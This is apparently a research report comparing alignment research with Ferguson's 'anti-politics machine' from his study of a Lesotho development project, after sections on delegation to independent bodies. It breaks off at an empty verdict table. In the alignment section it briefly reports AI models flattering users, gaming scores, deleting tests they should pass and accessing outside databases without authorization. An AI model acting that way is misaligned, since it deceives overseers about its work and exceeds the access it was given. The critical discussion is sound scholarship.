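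Some evidence suggests that governments delegate for this reason. Majone cites historical work on the United States, where nearly thirty states set up utility commissions between 1907 and 1922, apparently to stop cities from imposing terms that would scare off investment. Elgie and McMenamin (2005) found that the independence of French administrative authorities varied with the need for credible commitment in markets opening to competition. It also varied with the complexity of the policy, so expertise may matter more than Majone allows.

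Majone himself acknowledges some of the argument's limits. Politicians can delegate their powers but not their democratic legitimacy, and he considers this loss of legitimacy a drawback of delegation, sometimes the largest. He also holds that when a regulator's decision has serious effects outside its task, as when an environmental measure destroys jobs, only elected politicians should settle the conflict of values. Independence from elections also doesn't guarantee foresight. *The crisis of long-termism* finds it increasingly outdated to claim that the European Commission, the Court of Justice and the European Central Bank are especially able to pursue long-term goals, now that they govern from one emergency to the next.

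### Politicians as judges in their own cause

Pettit goes further and argues that democracy itself requires some depoliticization. He assumes that a democracy should be deliberative, deciding by reasons that citizens in general recognize as relevant to the common good. But elected politicians want to be re-elected, and nobody should judge their own cause. The clearest example is drawing electoral boundaries, which many countries therefore leave to commissions.

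The desire for re-election can also distort decisions less directly. Pettit recalls how George Bush, in the 1988 US presidential campaign, attacked Michael Dukakis, the governor of Massachusetts, over a horrific crime committed by a state prisoner on furlough, although the state's crime figures compared well with those elsewhere. Politicians can also win votes by condemning prostitution or drugs on moral grounds when regulation might do less harm than a ban. In disputes over where to put roads, prisons and airports, a small group that stands to lose a lot will organize better than a large group whose members each gain a little. Pettit proposes commissions for sentencing and for the moral questions, and Fishkin's randomly selected panels for the siting disputes. Parliament would keep ultimate control over the commissions, but at arm's length.

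Pettit concedes that taking power from the people's representatives is undemocratic if democracy exists to carry out the people's collective will. He prefers the view that democracy exists to make government follow the considerations citizens accept as relevant in public argument. On this view, elections are needed so that politicians look for policies the public has reason to support, but they can't ensure that politicians pursue only such policies, because majorities and well-connected insiders can both get their own interests into law. Citizens therefore need to be editors as well as authors, able to challenge decisions before courts, tribunals and ombudsmen, and those bodies can't do their work if the politicians under challenge control them.

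This is a strong case for courts, auditors and boundary commissions, but a weaker one for sentencing. Pettit wants his commission to judge sentencing practices by their total benefits and costs to the community. Some people believe that a murderer deserves a long sentence even if it prevents no further crime, and that brief excludes their view from the start. Habermas would say this turns a practical question into a technical one. The paper also simply assumes that regulating prostitution serves the common good better than prohibiting it. Politicians do exploit anger and moral feeling, but the people who have those feelings may still have an argument.

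### Telling good delegation from bad

Critics can accept the waterworks example and still object that it is too easy, because everybody in it wants water. People often disagree about a policy's goal. When they do, a later government that drops the policy may be giving in to temptation or doing what voters elected it to do, and an investor who loses money can't easily tell which. An article on Italy and the euro published by Social Europe argues that an electorate sometimes does well to limit its own future choices. Critics will object that the people bound by a commitment may not be the people who made it.

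In *Non-Majoritarian Institutions*, Voigt considers the charge that such bodies promote technocracy and strengthen populists, and argues that they differ too much to be judged as a group. A few questions help distinguish these institutions. They draw largely on Majone and Pettit, though neither lists them in this form.

- Who chose the goal? Delegation is easier to defend if elected representatives set the goal in public and can revise it. It is harder if the body chooses its own goal, or if its choice of means decides who wins and loses.
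- What is the temptation? A defender should be able to describe the promise that politicians would break, or the personal interest that would bias them, and explain why the new body doesn't share it. "Voters might choose differently" is not enough.
- Who can take the power back, and at what cost? If ministers can interfere at no cost, nobody will believe the commitment. If hardly anyone can ever interfere, the body has escaped democratic control.
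- Who is heard? The body should give reasons that outsiders can challenge, and people affected by its decisions should be able to dispute the question as well as the answer.

Elected politicians could take power back from Germany's Bundesbank more easily than from the European Central Bank. The Bundesbank was famously independent, but its independence rested on a 1957 law that an ordinary parliamentary majority could change. In 1990 Chancellor Helmut Kohl imposed monetary union with East Germany over the objections of the bank's president. The European Central Bank's independence rests on a treaty, and with minor exceptions the member states can change its status only by unanimous consent. When Majone wrote in 1998, the bank's only formal accountability requirement was an annual report. He thought this was partly justified, because a new bank had to earn a reputation quickly and had no European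 government to work with, but he also thought its designers could have made it more accountable.

He preferred the German procedure for mergers. The Minister of Economics can overrule the Cartel Office, but must first obtain the opinion of another independent body, the Monopoly Commission, which makes interference visible and politically risky. Ministers have rarely overruled the office. Where overruling is harder, politicians may attack the institution instead. Thatcher (2022), in *Reversing delegation*, observes that elected officials have challenged the legitimacy of independent bodies and sometimes tried to take their powers back, so delegation has not reliably kept issues out of political debate.

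These questions are about whether a delegation is justified, not whether it meets the three conditions for depoliticization. Boundary commissions, for instance, may be justified without meeting them. Politicians who draw their own districts can make themselves very hard to remove, so having a commission draw the map instead may give voters more power over their representatives. Pettit calls this depoliticization because politicians no longer make the decision. It doesn't meet the three stricter conditions, provided that accountability has risen and people can still argue about the map.

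## Ferguson's study of a development project in Lesotho

In 1982, James Ferguson went to Lesotho, a small, mountainous country surrounded by South Africa, to study a rural development project. When Parliament gave the Bank of England control of interest rates, everyone involved knew that power was changing hands, but the people working on the Lesotho project believed their work had nothing to do with politics. In *The Anti-Politics Machine*, Ferguson (1990) argues that the project strengthened the state's presence in the region while obscuring political realities.

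In a 2013 interview with the journal Humanity, Ferguson recalled that failed projects were so common in Lesotho that there was little point in showing that another had failed. He wanted to know what the projects were actually doing.

### Miners described as farmers

A 1975 World Bank report described Lesotho as a traditional peasant society almost untouched by modern economic development. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2022), the report said that poor soil and failed crops had driven young men to look for work in South Africa. It recommended helping farmers produce more and connecting them to markets for their crops and livestock.

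Men from Lesotho had been working in South African mines for more than a century. More than 60% of the young men in the area worked there and sent money home. Even in the best years a typical household grew less than half of its food. Most of its money came from miners, or from selling services and beer to people with mining income. Freund (1990) put agriculture at roughly 6% of national income in *The Ironies of Development*, a review of the book. When villagers complained about being poor, they mostly talked about the mining companies' labour practices and South Africa's immigration laws, which no agricultural project could change.

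The Bank's experts knew about the migrants and got many of their facts right, but they went wrong when they turned those facts into a story. Cochrane, in *Constructing “Development” (Ferguson, 1990)*, quotes Ferguson's verdict that the statistics were "always wrong in the same way", meaning that the errors nearly always made Lesotho look more like a standard poor farming country. Ferguson also objected to explaining the country's poverty by its geography, since nobody would say that people in the South Bronx are poor because the area lacks natural resources.

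The economists misunderstood why many families kept large herds of underfed cattle and rarely sold any, even when they were short of money. They concluded that the animals were too poor to sell or that their owners couldn't reach a market. But the owners Ferguson interviewed knew where the market was, how to get there and what cattle were fetching almost from day to day. Figures from a decade later, from the United Nations food agency, FAO, also count against the idea of a missing market. Most cattle changed hands informally between producers. A sample of 90 male cattle fetched an average of 443 maloti, while farmers got 340 at rural auctions, though the two groups of animals may not have been comparable.

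Ferguson called the local rules about cattle the "bovine mystique". Men used cattle to pay bridewealth, the payment a groom's family makes to the bride's, and to save for when they were too old or injured to work in the mines. They sold an animal when poverty forced them to, but otherwise resisted treating the herd as a store of cash. This made a man's savings hard for anyone else in the household to spend, and Freund notes that wives often resented it. Ferguson traced the mystique to the power relations of an economy that depended on men leaving to work elsewhere, so it was not an ancient custom that had survived for lack of a market. The villagers also argued about it among themselves.

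### What happened at Thaba-Tseka

The Thaba-Tseka project ran from 1975 to 1984 in the mountains of Lesotho. Astral Codex Ten names its funders as the Canadian International Development Agency, the World Bank, the British Overseas Development Ministry and the government of Lesotho. Ludewig's *Reading Notes* lists the FAO among the agencies that started it.

Lesotho's government had its own reasons to be interested in the area. The ruling National Party had lost the 1970 election and refused to leave office. It declared a state of emergency, raided its opponents' homes and funded paramilitary groups to intimidate them. Thaba-Tseka had many opposition supporters, who had learned not to discuss politics openly.

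The first phase provided a regional centre, a road, better seed and other farm supplies, and a network of agricultural advisers. Since only about 5% of the land was suitable for crops, the planners concentrated on livestock and meant to divide the grazing land into eight blocks of 4,000 hectares. The project had no legal power to limit herds or keep anyone's animals out, though the planners seem to have assumed that they could regulate the land as they liked.

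The extracts in Cochrane's *Practicing "Development" (Ferguson, 1990)* describe how the project then fenced 1,500 hectares for a grazing association, with a chief's permission. According to Ludewig, the association admitted only owners of high-quality animals. In 1979 a Canadian evaluation called the association an outstanding achievement. By the end of 1980, people had cut or knocked down much of the fence, stolen the gates and burned down the manager's office, and everyone's animals were grazing on the land again.

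Stock owners also gave practical reasons for refusing improved breeds. They said the animals would die in the high pastures or would need fodder, which was expensive to buy and which families could grow only on land they needed for food. Officials almost always recorded these objections as a lack of understanding.

Around 1980 the livestock scheme grew into an "integrated rural development" project that also covered services, infrastructure and local government. It planted woodlots for fuel and tried to breed ponies. The government took some of the villagers' best fields for these efforts without compensation. People broke into the woodlots and uprooted the saplings, and someone drove the whole herd of ponies over a cliff. The project's officials wondered why. A local student explained in a term paper that the project had promised jobs to people who lost their fields, employed them for two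 months and then fired them as unfit.

At its peak the project gave many hundreds of people unskilled work, mainly building roads. It recruited them through Village Development Committees, which were organs of the ruling party, and people often alleged that party supporters got the jobs. When Ferguson asked the project coordinator about this in 1983, the coordinator seemed genuinely unaware of the connection. He said the government had told the project to hire through the committees, and added, "We can't afford to get involved with politics."

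The project failed by its own standards. Farming hardly changed, and Freund says the new road mainly brought cheaper consumer goods into the district, which people paid for with rising mine wages. The planners had tried to move authority from the capital to the district, but the central government blocked that and used the project's resources to strengthen its own administration. The government had made Thaba-Tseka the capital of a new district, and the town also served as a military base. Ferguson thought the project's most visible effect in one village may have been the larger number of soldiers in the region.

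### The argument

Ferguson's argument combines several claims, and anyone applying it to another field, such as alignment research, needs evidence for each.

1. A development agency needs problems that its own tools can treat. The agencies at Thaba-Tseka had programmes for crops, livestock and roads, but none for wages in South African mines.
2. Its experts therefore describe the country in a way that fits those tools. They needn't lie. An analysis that gives the agency nothing to do is useless to it, so colleagues discard the analysis, however accurate it is.
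3. Politics drops out of the description. The World Bank's writers knew that Lesotho's government was unpopular and unelected, but they couldn't say so in a Bank report. The state appears there as a neutral instrument for delivering services.
4. The project fails, because it treats conditions that don't exist or that it has no power to change. A 1978 appraisal admitted that the technical measures meant little without structural reforms beyond the project's reach.
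5. The failed project still has regular effects, such as roads, offices and new procedures.
6. These effects extend bureaucratic power. Ferguson calls them instrument-effects, because they work as instruments of power although they were not the project's aim.
7. Nobody needs to have planned this result. The coordinator could help the ruling party reward its supporters while sincerely trying to stay out of politics.

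The evidence for the first four claims is strong because Ferguson could compare the agencies' documents with what he found in the villages. One project is not enough evidence for the word "regular" in the fifth claim. The sixth and seventh claims depend on how much of the state's expansion the project caused.

The idea that a failure can have useful effects for those in power comes from the French philosopher Michel Foucault. In *Discipline and Punish* (1975), he argued that prison reforms of doubtful benefit to prisoners still produced better techniques for watching and controlling people, inside and outside prisons. Ferguson told the journal *Humanity* that he had drawn a parallel between the kinds of power involved, but didn't want to treat Lesotho as a prison. A prison houses and feeds everyone in it, which Lesotho's government did not do for its population.

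Ferguson also distinguished his view from that of the political scientist James Scott, whose *Seeing Like a State* (1998) describes governments that simplify a society so that they can see and direct it. The government of Lesotho controlled very little before the project and not much more afterwards, but it had more offices and employees, and its citizens had to go through more procedures. Ferguson called this state power "swarming" rather than controlling. The government's continued incompetence is therefore not an objection to his argument.

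### Rendering technical

In *The Will to Improve*, the anthropologist Tania Murray Li (2007) applied Ferguson's argument to Indonesia. She coined the phrase "rendering technical" for the practices by which experts turn a messy situation into something they can manage. They draw a boundary around a problem, collect information about what lies inside it and devise techniques to act on it. The solutions available to them influence which problems they see. They usually leave out who owns the land and who has the law and the police on their side, so they study what poor people lack rather than how other people keep them poor.

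Li had seen experts try to put those questions back. In the early 1990s a development agency hired her to report on land tenure in the highlands of Sulawesi, where a programme was encouraging hill farmers to plant cacao. She found that richer people on the coast had used the programme as an excuse to grab hillside land, claiming they would use it more efficiently. In response, the project's directors hired an Indonesian lawyer to help the farmers document their land rights. The provincial governor then issued an edict declaring that there was no customary land in Central Sulawesi. When Li wrote, people were still using the edict to justify taking land.

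This complicates the idea that experts leave politics out because of their training. The directors were willing to deal with the politics once somebody showed them the problem, but they depended on the governor, who wasn't. An agency that wants to keep working in a province has good reason not to raise the issue of land again.

Like Ferguson, Li doesn't think improvement schemes need a hidden motive. Conservationists defended a national park in Sulawesi even though the drug companies that might have profited from its plants had not arrived and perhaps never would. But she also describes governments that deliberately used development to contain opposition. In Indonesia, President Suharto's regime used it to turn peasants who had been demanding land reform into people who would vote as instructed and concentrate on better farming.

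Li differs from Ferguson mainly over how well "rendering technical" works. She calls it "a project, not a secure accomplishment", because the questions that experts exclude don't go away. She uses "government" for the attempt to direct how people live and "politics" for their challenges to it, and thinks each provokes the other. Experts may answer a protest with another technical programme, which people may then contest. In the Sulawesi highlands, Li traced results ranging from compliance to political mobilization and violent attack.

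### One case, and a machine without a driver

Thaba-Tseka was one of more than 200 development projects in Lesotho by Freund's count, and Ferguson studied it at an unusually bad time, when its grander schemes were collapsing. Freund finds Ferguson's thesis that development extends the state fertile but "somewhat unproven". Later work offers some support. A discussion of Hughes's *From Enslavement to Environmentalism* cites two studies alongside Ferguson's as evidence that projects meant to decentralize power had pushed the state deeper into the countryside. In Lesotho, an American scheme later set up new grazing areas that, according to Cultural Survival's *Native American Reservations in Africa?*, reflected the concerns of foreign conservationists more than the interests of stock owners. These cases suggest that the pattern recurs but can't show how often, since scholars may be more likely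 to write about projects that went wrong.

Depoliticization may also have begun later than talk of development did. Aerni-Flessner (2014), in *Development, politics, and the centralization of state power in Lesotho, 1960-75*, found that politicians in Lesotho used the language of development from 1960 to 1970 to debate what political participation should mean. He accepts Ferguson's phrase for the aid that came from the mid-1970s onwards. If he is right, development talk isn't inherently depoliticizing, and one has to look at who uses it and what money comes with it.

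Another objection is that the argument is functionalist, meaning that it explains why something exists by the purpose it serves. Humanity's interviewers invited this objection when they said that extending state power is the "latent function" of development and explains why development continues despite its failures. A useful effect doesn't explain why development continues unless something connects that effect to the cause. Ferguson didn't take up their phrase. He replied that he had set out to describe what projects do, which doesn't require explaining why they exist. He also gave a modest reason why agencies keep going. They use their reports to argue for more money and to explain why the next project will turn out differently.

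That accounts for the agencies, but not for the growth of the state, much of which the government's own motives seem to explain. Rulers who had lost an election had good reason to want a road, an office and soldiers in an opposition area, and Freund regards extending the state as the authorities' real, unspoken interest in such projects. The claim that nobody need have planned the result is therefore more convincing about the foreign experts than about the ruling party. It would help to know whether similar mountain districts without a big project got as many roads and soldiers in the same years. If they did, the anti-politics machine added little to what the government would have done anyway.

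The villagers in Ferguson's study cut fences, argue about breeds and uproot trees, so it seems unfair to object that the machine he describes leaves no room in his evidence for the people it works on. According to Ludewig's notes, local farmers also went around the grazing association and pressed the government to lift its restrictions. But the evidence counts against Ferguson's more sweeping statement that the machine depoliticizes "everything it touches". He qualified that himself by saying that the apolitical picture suspends the effects of politics only to the extent that it succeeds. The villagers knew that the project was political. If they kept quiet, it was because they feared the government, not because an agronomist had persuaded them that land was a technical matter.

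This means Lesotho doesn't neatly fit the three conditions of depoliticization. There was a real choice about who would lose their fields, and the project presented it as a matter of firewood and ponies. But the government had suppressed open political contest in 1970, five years before the project started, so technical language can't have caused that. The language may have done more to reduce accountability abroad. Canadian and British voters were helping to pay for the project, and some of them might have objected if the reports they relied on had described an unelected party handing out jobs and seizing land.

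## Whether alignment research works as an anti-politics machine

In 2022 Astral Codex Ten published an anonymous reader's essay for effective altruists about Ferguson's book. Effective altruists try to do the most good with their money and careers, and their ideas and donations helped build the AI safety field. The essay describes a hypothetical World Bank study of an American suburb. The bank's economists would notice that most households grow fruit or vegetables but earn little from them, that people complain about their long commutes, and that they won't sell their retirement accounts even when they could use the cash. All of this would be true, but the economists might still conclude that the suburb was full of subsistence farmers who couldn't reach a market.

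The essay's main lesson is that effective altruists need to talk to people as well as measure things. A randomized trial can't detect a side effect that nobody thought to measure, though the people living with it may know all about it. The author proposed paying a handful of trained anthropologists to spend a few years inside organisations such as GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest alignment groups. They would study how the staff make decisions, what the staff treat as evidence, and which concerns their way of talking leads them to overlook. The author also wanted effective altruists to learn about a place before trying to improve it, and to remember that a project that looks purely technical can make a government more powerful.

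The essay doesn't predict what the anthropologists would find, and its examples come mostly from foreign aid. Nobody seems to have published a point-by-point comparison of alignment research with Ferguson's anti-politics machine, so the comparison below is original to this report. It follows his seven claims in order.

### Problems that fit the tools

Ferguson starts from the claim that a development agency needs problems its own tools can address. The agencies in Lesotho had programmes for crops and roads, while alignment researchers have training methods, tests, filters and ways of examining what happens inside a model.

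*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier et al., 2026), whose co-authors include staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, lists the harms that safety alignment deals with and the typical remedy for each. For discrimination, the remedies are training on human feedback, correcting biased data and giving the model written principles. For privacy, they are data filtering, privacy-preserving training and access controls. For election interference and market manipulation, they are policy constraints, release conditions and monitoring. Developers apply nearly all of these remedies to their own products. A landlord who uses a model to turn away tenants can appear in this list only as a source of biased outputs.

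The same authors explain that the field grew this way because preventing harm has clearer criteria for success than promoting a good life, and because people can agree more easily on what a model should not do. That is a sensible reason for choosing a problem, but it is also the kind Ferguson describes. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, a 2025 literature review, repeats an earlier observation that the field has concentrated on reward learning, which means inferring from people's choices or ratings what a system should pursue. The review warns that a technical focus can crowd out the question of which values to pursue.

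Funding has encouraged this. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) points to OpenAI's grants for technical research on superhuman systems, and to $336 million that the foundation Open Philanthropy directed to AI safety research. The $336 million is weaker evidence, because the total doesn't show how much went to technical work.

Researchers' training matters too. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) asked experts in AI safety and AI ethics about interviews, surveys, fieldwork and other research on people. Technical researchers were more likely to undervalue these methods and worked less often with other disciplines, largely because they were unfamiliar with the methods and had different ideas of what counts as knowledge. An engineer who has never run an interview study is unlikely to propose one, so such studies can be left out without anyone deciding to exclude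 them.

Ferguson's claim fits what alignment research does now better than it fits how the field began. The agencies in Lesotho had their tools before they had the project, whereas Bostrom and Yudkowsky were writing about dangerous machines well before anyone had broken the danger into engineering tasks. People looking for tractable problems would probably not have started with superintelligence.

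### A machine that seems out of control

Ferguson also claims that experts describe a place in a way that fits their tools. A Marxian critique published in 2024 makes a similar charge against what it calls the "alignment problem thesis". Its main evidence is a March 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. The letter asked companies for a six-month pause in developing systems at least as powerful as GPT-4.

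1. People treat AI as something with a will of its own. This is a kind of animism, a shortcut for explaining machines they don't understand. Marx wrote of factory machinery as if demons powered it, and people in the 1980s talked about personal computers as if they had volition.
2. If the machines have a will, AI development itself seems to be escaping human control. But, as the political theorist Langdon Winner said of earlier technologies, behind industrialization there are always industrialists. Governments write AI strategies, the Saudi crown prince directs an AI-run city project called Neom, and companies decide how fast to go.
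3. People who think they have lost control try to regain it with better algorithms or better ethical principles. The letter's companion policy brief asked for much more public money for technical alignment research.
4. Humans already control AI, but only a few of them do. The alignment problem is therefore political, and solving it requires public participation, including the chance to refuse a technology. In San Francisco, protests in 2022 stopped the police from deploying armed robots.

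Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* finds an early version of the fear of machine dominance in a 1960 essay by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned that more efficient machines brought this catastrophe nearer. On this view, the danger comes from the machine itself, whatever its users do with it, which helps explain why people might look for the solution there too.

The argument that humans already control AI conflates two kinds of control. An executive who decides to train a model controls whether it exists, but not necessarily what it does. If a coding assistant deletes the tests it should have passed, nobody chose that deletion, even though somebody chose to build the assistant. Winner's point about industrialists is a good answer to anyone who thinks AI develops without people deciding that it should, but it doesn't help an engineer who can't stop the assistant from deleting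 tests.

The open letter also fits the critique poorly. It asked companies to stop, and governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. This is a political demand that assumes somebody is in a position to say no. The World Bank's writers could never have asked Lesotho's government to stand down. The critique is stronger when applied to the companion brief, which did propose research as part of the solution, though a person can want both more alignment research and more power for voters over the companies.

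The largest difference from Lesotho is that the technical problem may be real. Ferguson could compare the isolated peasant economy the World Bank described with the actual villages and show that it didn't exist. AI models do show misaligned behaviour. They flatter their users, find ways to score well without doing the job, and have got into outside databases without authorization. Experts can still define a real problem too narrowly, which Li's concept of "rendering technical" covers. But to make the full comparison with Lesotho, a critic has to show more than that alignment researchers use technical language.

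### Who decides what counts as knowledge

Ferguson also argued that colleagues discard an accurate analysis if it gives the agency nothing to do. Testing whether this happens in alignment research requires finding out how people in the field decide what counts as knowledge. The anthropologists would have done roughly that at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

Ahmed and colleagues (2024) come close to that in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. They analysed how the AI safety community forms and spreads its ideas through web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers and prize competitions. They argue that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, existential risk and longtermism (which gives great moral weight to the far future) have merged into one community. Its recruiting and research reinforce each other. For example,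 a student may join a reading group, find the forums, take a job at an AI company and spend the evenings reading safety papers that forum members recommend. Members also work in universities and policy organisations, so the community's ideas reach governments by several routes.

This explains how a shared outlook could last, but it doesn't show which analyses the community discards. Ahmed and colleagues chose not to study parallel communities such as AI ethics in depth, so they can't establish that AI safety is more closed than its rivals. They also picked an unusual moment. Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that they chose the subject in 2022 because Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire later convicted of fraud, was putting large sums into the field. Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, announced a talk on this research and on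 a second study, then unfinished, of how people in alignment work. That study would test Ferguson's claim more directly.

The most direct evidence of a filter comes from computing more generally. Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf edited the journal issue that carried Ahmed's paper and collected work about power in AI that its authors had struggled to publish. Metcalf told Hendrix that many earlier reviewers had said something like "don't name power", or had complained that the papers were too negative or generalized too much about people. This sounds a lot like what Ferguson described, but it is only Metcalf's account. Some of the complaints may have been fair, and the reviewers may have had no connection to alignment.

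People who follow the field closely disagree about how closed it is. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem, shedding academia's baggage and perhaps some of its strengths. A reader replied that most participants in MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, publish at a main conference. If so, other computer scientists get a chance to find their mistakes. That is a real check, but it does little for someone who objects that researchers are asking the wrong question, since most political scientists and benefit claimants don't review for those conferences.

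### Where the politics goes

Ferguson's third claim is that the description leaves out politics, as when the World Bank's report did not mention that Lesotho's government was unelected. The equivalent in alignment would be describing a choice between people's interests as a property of a model.

Laukkonen and colleagues say that safety work contains a "hidden value system". For example, few people object when a model refuses to help build a bomb, but the same model may help someone run a factory farm more efficiently, which some people consider a grave wrong. A company that counts how often its model refuses harmful requests has already decided to count the bomb request as harmful but not the farm request. Laukkonen and colleagues add that these values tend to be fixed and to rest on the assumption that everyone agrees about what is harmful.

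The word "human" can also hide choices. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard alignment technique, trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. Data annotators rate and label material for AI companies. Ahmed, recalling a lecture by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, told Hendrix that they earn very little and see psychologically disturbing material. According to the Marxian critique, these workers help make AI but have no say in what it is for. The phrase "human preferences" doesn't distinguish an annotator's opinion from an annotator's attempt to follow the company's instructions.

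*Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* lists political risk among the less common reasons researchers give for working on value alignment. *Beyond Personhood* (2024) argues that aligning AI with human values becomes a political project once one looks past the model to the people who made it. The questions are then how a group with conflicting wishes should decide and what would make its decision legitimate, and a more accurate reward model doesn't answer either of them.

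Other safety researchers bring politics back into the discussion. In *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) catalogue technical tools that could help governments oversee AI, but warn against relying on technical fixes for social problems, partly because this can mean too little democratic oversight. Luccioni, a co-author, is one of the critics who say that talk of catastrophe depoliticizes AI. The position paper *Sociopolitical Risks of AI* argues that alignment work on individual models can't resolve some harms to political life. It cites research showing that people who search political topics with a language model seek confirmation of their views more than people who use a conventional search engine, even when the sources are balanced.

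*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) interviewed safety researchers between March 2023 and February 2024. The most common story of catastrophe was a takeover by misaligned machines, but some interviewees worried instead about inequality, failing institutions or a gradual loss of human influence. Concentrated power is a familiar worry in the field. Effective altruists have warned one another that safety policy could centralize control of AI and so make a takeover easier. Laukkonen and colleagues want many legitimate centres of oversight for a similar reason.

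Much of the technical writing leaves out politics, but the field as a whole does not. Specialization explains some of this. Readers don't expect a paper on detecting deception to include a theory of democracy, and a minister can also read a governance paper. Ferguson's claim would be stronger if the people who decide whether to release a model saw only the technical writing.

AI ethics has faced the same accusation. *Technology Ethics in Action* (2022) argues that speaking of AI "ethics" instead of AI "politics" can depoliticize what companies do and leave less room for real debate. If both fields leave politics out, the reason may be more what companies are comfortable discussing than alignment's methods.

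### Success by whose measure

The Thaba-Tseka project failed by its own standards. It is much harder to say whether alignment research is failing. Laukkonen and colleagues report that early language models refused almost no harmful requests and that current ones refuse more than 97%. Models also follow instructions more reliably. But these refusals are only indirect evidence of whether the field can achieve its larger aim of keeping control of systems far more capable than people.

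Outsiders have checked few results in alignment research. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, looked for signs of good practice in ten alignment papers. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Four reported how a method performed in the worst case or under attack. This was a small pilot with one person coding the papers, and the true share of papers with independent checks could be as high as about 28%. Even so, it's hard to tell whether a project has failed when mostly its own members judge the results.

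Nine of the ten papers discussed their limitations seriously, which seems to set them apart from Lesotho, where a Canadian evaluation praised a grazing association whose fences people soon tore down. But admitting failure doesn't by itself stop an anti-politics machine. Alignment researchers who show that a safeguard doesn't work also make a case for more alignment research, and the Lesotho project went on for six years after its planners conceded in 1978 that their technical measures meant little without structural reform.

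If researchers admitted that a problem was someone else's to solve, that would count more against comparing alignment research to an anti-politics machine. Reuel and colleagues do this when they say that solving every problem in their catalogue wouldn't solve AI governance. They add that many of the remaining problems may need mainly non-technical solutions, such as giving affected countries a proper part in international decisions.

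Ferguson expected failure partly because the agencies had no power over wages in South African mines. Some alignment problems may be like this. Laukkonen and colleagues point out that users may prefer flattery to the truth. A researcher can train a model to flatter people less, but if users then move to a competitor's model, the obstacle is the market, which an alignment team can't do much about, however good its methods are.

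### What alignment does for the companies that sell AI

The next two claims are that even a failed project has regular effects, and that these effects extend bureaucratic power. Alignment research does have regular effects. Laukkonen and colleagues credit safety work with producing test teams, benchmarks, company policies and release conditions, which in turn led to the risk categories in the EU's AI Act and voluntary commitments at the international summits. Similar procedures now appear in many places, much as offices and forms did in Lesotho. But some of them constrain the companies, so it is harder to say whose power they extend.

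The more pointed accusation is that alignment work mainly makes models usable and sellable, and so strengthens the companies that develop them. This could happen because safety researchers and customers both want models that follow instructions, the researchers so that people can steer them and the customers because they are useful. After only its initial training, a language model predicts text, and it may respond to a question with more questions because lists of questions are common in its data. Training on human feedback gets it to answer.

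The word "mainly" needs more evidence than this. One could offer customers the same model with and without alignment training and compare how much they use and pay for each. It would be more revealing to look at which safety techniques companies adopt. If they readily adopt methods that please customers but ignore equally effective ones that make a model slower or delay its release, that would suggest that sales determine which safety work gets used. One would also have to estimate what companies would have done without a safety field, since a business that needs an obedient product will presumably pay someone to make it.

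Some evidence supports the first part. Laukkonen and colleagues say that the successes of safety alignment increased the use of AI around the world and enabled companies to release more and more capable models to the public. They openly count this commercial effect as an achievement. But they don't estimate how much of the growth came from alignment, and some safety measures reduce sales, at least in the short run. For example, a company can't charge for a dangerous model it holds back.

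They reply that getting systems to do what people intend is a necessary building block. If researchers can't manage that, they are unlikely to manage anything more ambitious, such as getting AI to support human flourishing. A technique can also serve profit and safety at once. In the 1850s, Elisha Otis demonstrated a brake that stopped a lift from falling when its rope broke. The brake protected passengers. It also helped to make tall buildings practical and city land more valuable, but the landowners' profits were not evidence that the brake didn't work.

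This answers the claim that alignment is only a way of selling AI well, but it doesn't answer Ferguson well, because his argument never required the project to be useless. The road to Thaba-Tseka brought villagers cheaper goods as well as soldiers. A company that can reliably make a model do what the company intends has more influence over the model's users than one whose model behaves erratically, so who chose those intentions matters more as alignment improves. Laukkonen and colleagues themselves say that the question of who specifies a model's values is neglected.

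Ferguson's term "instrument-effects" fits companies awkwardly, however, because it covers only effects that were not a project's aim. A company aims to sell its product, so if its alignment team helps it do that, ordinary self-interest explains the result. The term fits better when people with nothing to sell end up strengthening AI developers.

The founding of DeepMind and OpenAI may be an example of an instrument-effect. The philosopher Émile Torres, who worked on AI safety before becoming one of its harshest critics, told Hendrix that Yudkowsky played an integral part in getting both companies started. If so, some of the people who warned most loudly about advanced AI helped start the race to build it. Torres may be biased against the field, and nobody knows how soon others would have founded similar companies. But in the *Big Picture AI Safety* interviews, safety researchers also named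 encouraging a race among the field's mistakes. If they are right, the founding of these companies is a better example of an instrument-effect than any training technique.

Governments could gain power too. Reuel and colleagues discuss hardware that would let officials monitor how people use advanced chips. It could make the private development of the largest models more visible, but it could also help a government spy on people who use the same hardware legitimately. Many of the tools in their catalogue are still hypothetical, so this effect is only a possibility for now. Even so, it resembles what happened in Lesotho more closely than most of the critics' claims about companies do.

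### Whether anybody meant it

Ferguson's last claim, that nobody needs to have planned the result, fits many of the people who work on AI. Torres told Hendrix that many employees of the leading companies don't share the ideas that led to the companies' founding, or don't know about them. Ahmed described computer science professors who took money from Bankman-Fried's fund to get a term off teaching and thought of it as just another grant. Such people could strengthen a movement or a company while thinking only about their own research, much as the coordinator in Lesotho helped the ruling party while trying to avoid politics.

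But the critics also describe a plan. Metcalf spoke of a "very deliberate effort to change the course of science", and said effective altruist and longtermist non-profits spend $10 million a year on fellowships in Congress. Ahmed said people on the web forums had suggested not mentioning a project's links to effective altruism. If these accounts are accurate, they may be good reasons to object, but a movement that deliberately recruits, funds and conceals isn't a machine in Ferguson's sense. It is closer to an ordinary political campaign, which opponents can answer by exposing the funding and arguing back.

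Both accounts can be true of different people, as they seem to have been of the foreign experts and the ruling party in Lesotho. An engineer may not notice that a better training method gives an employer more power, but it's hard to believe that the employer doesn't notice.

### A verdict on each claim

| Ferguson's claim | Verdict for alignment research | Evidence that could change it |
|---|---|---|
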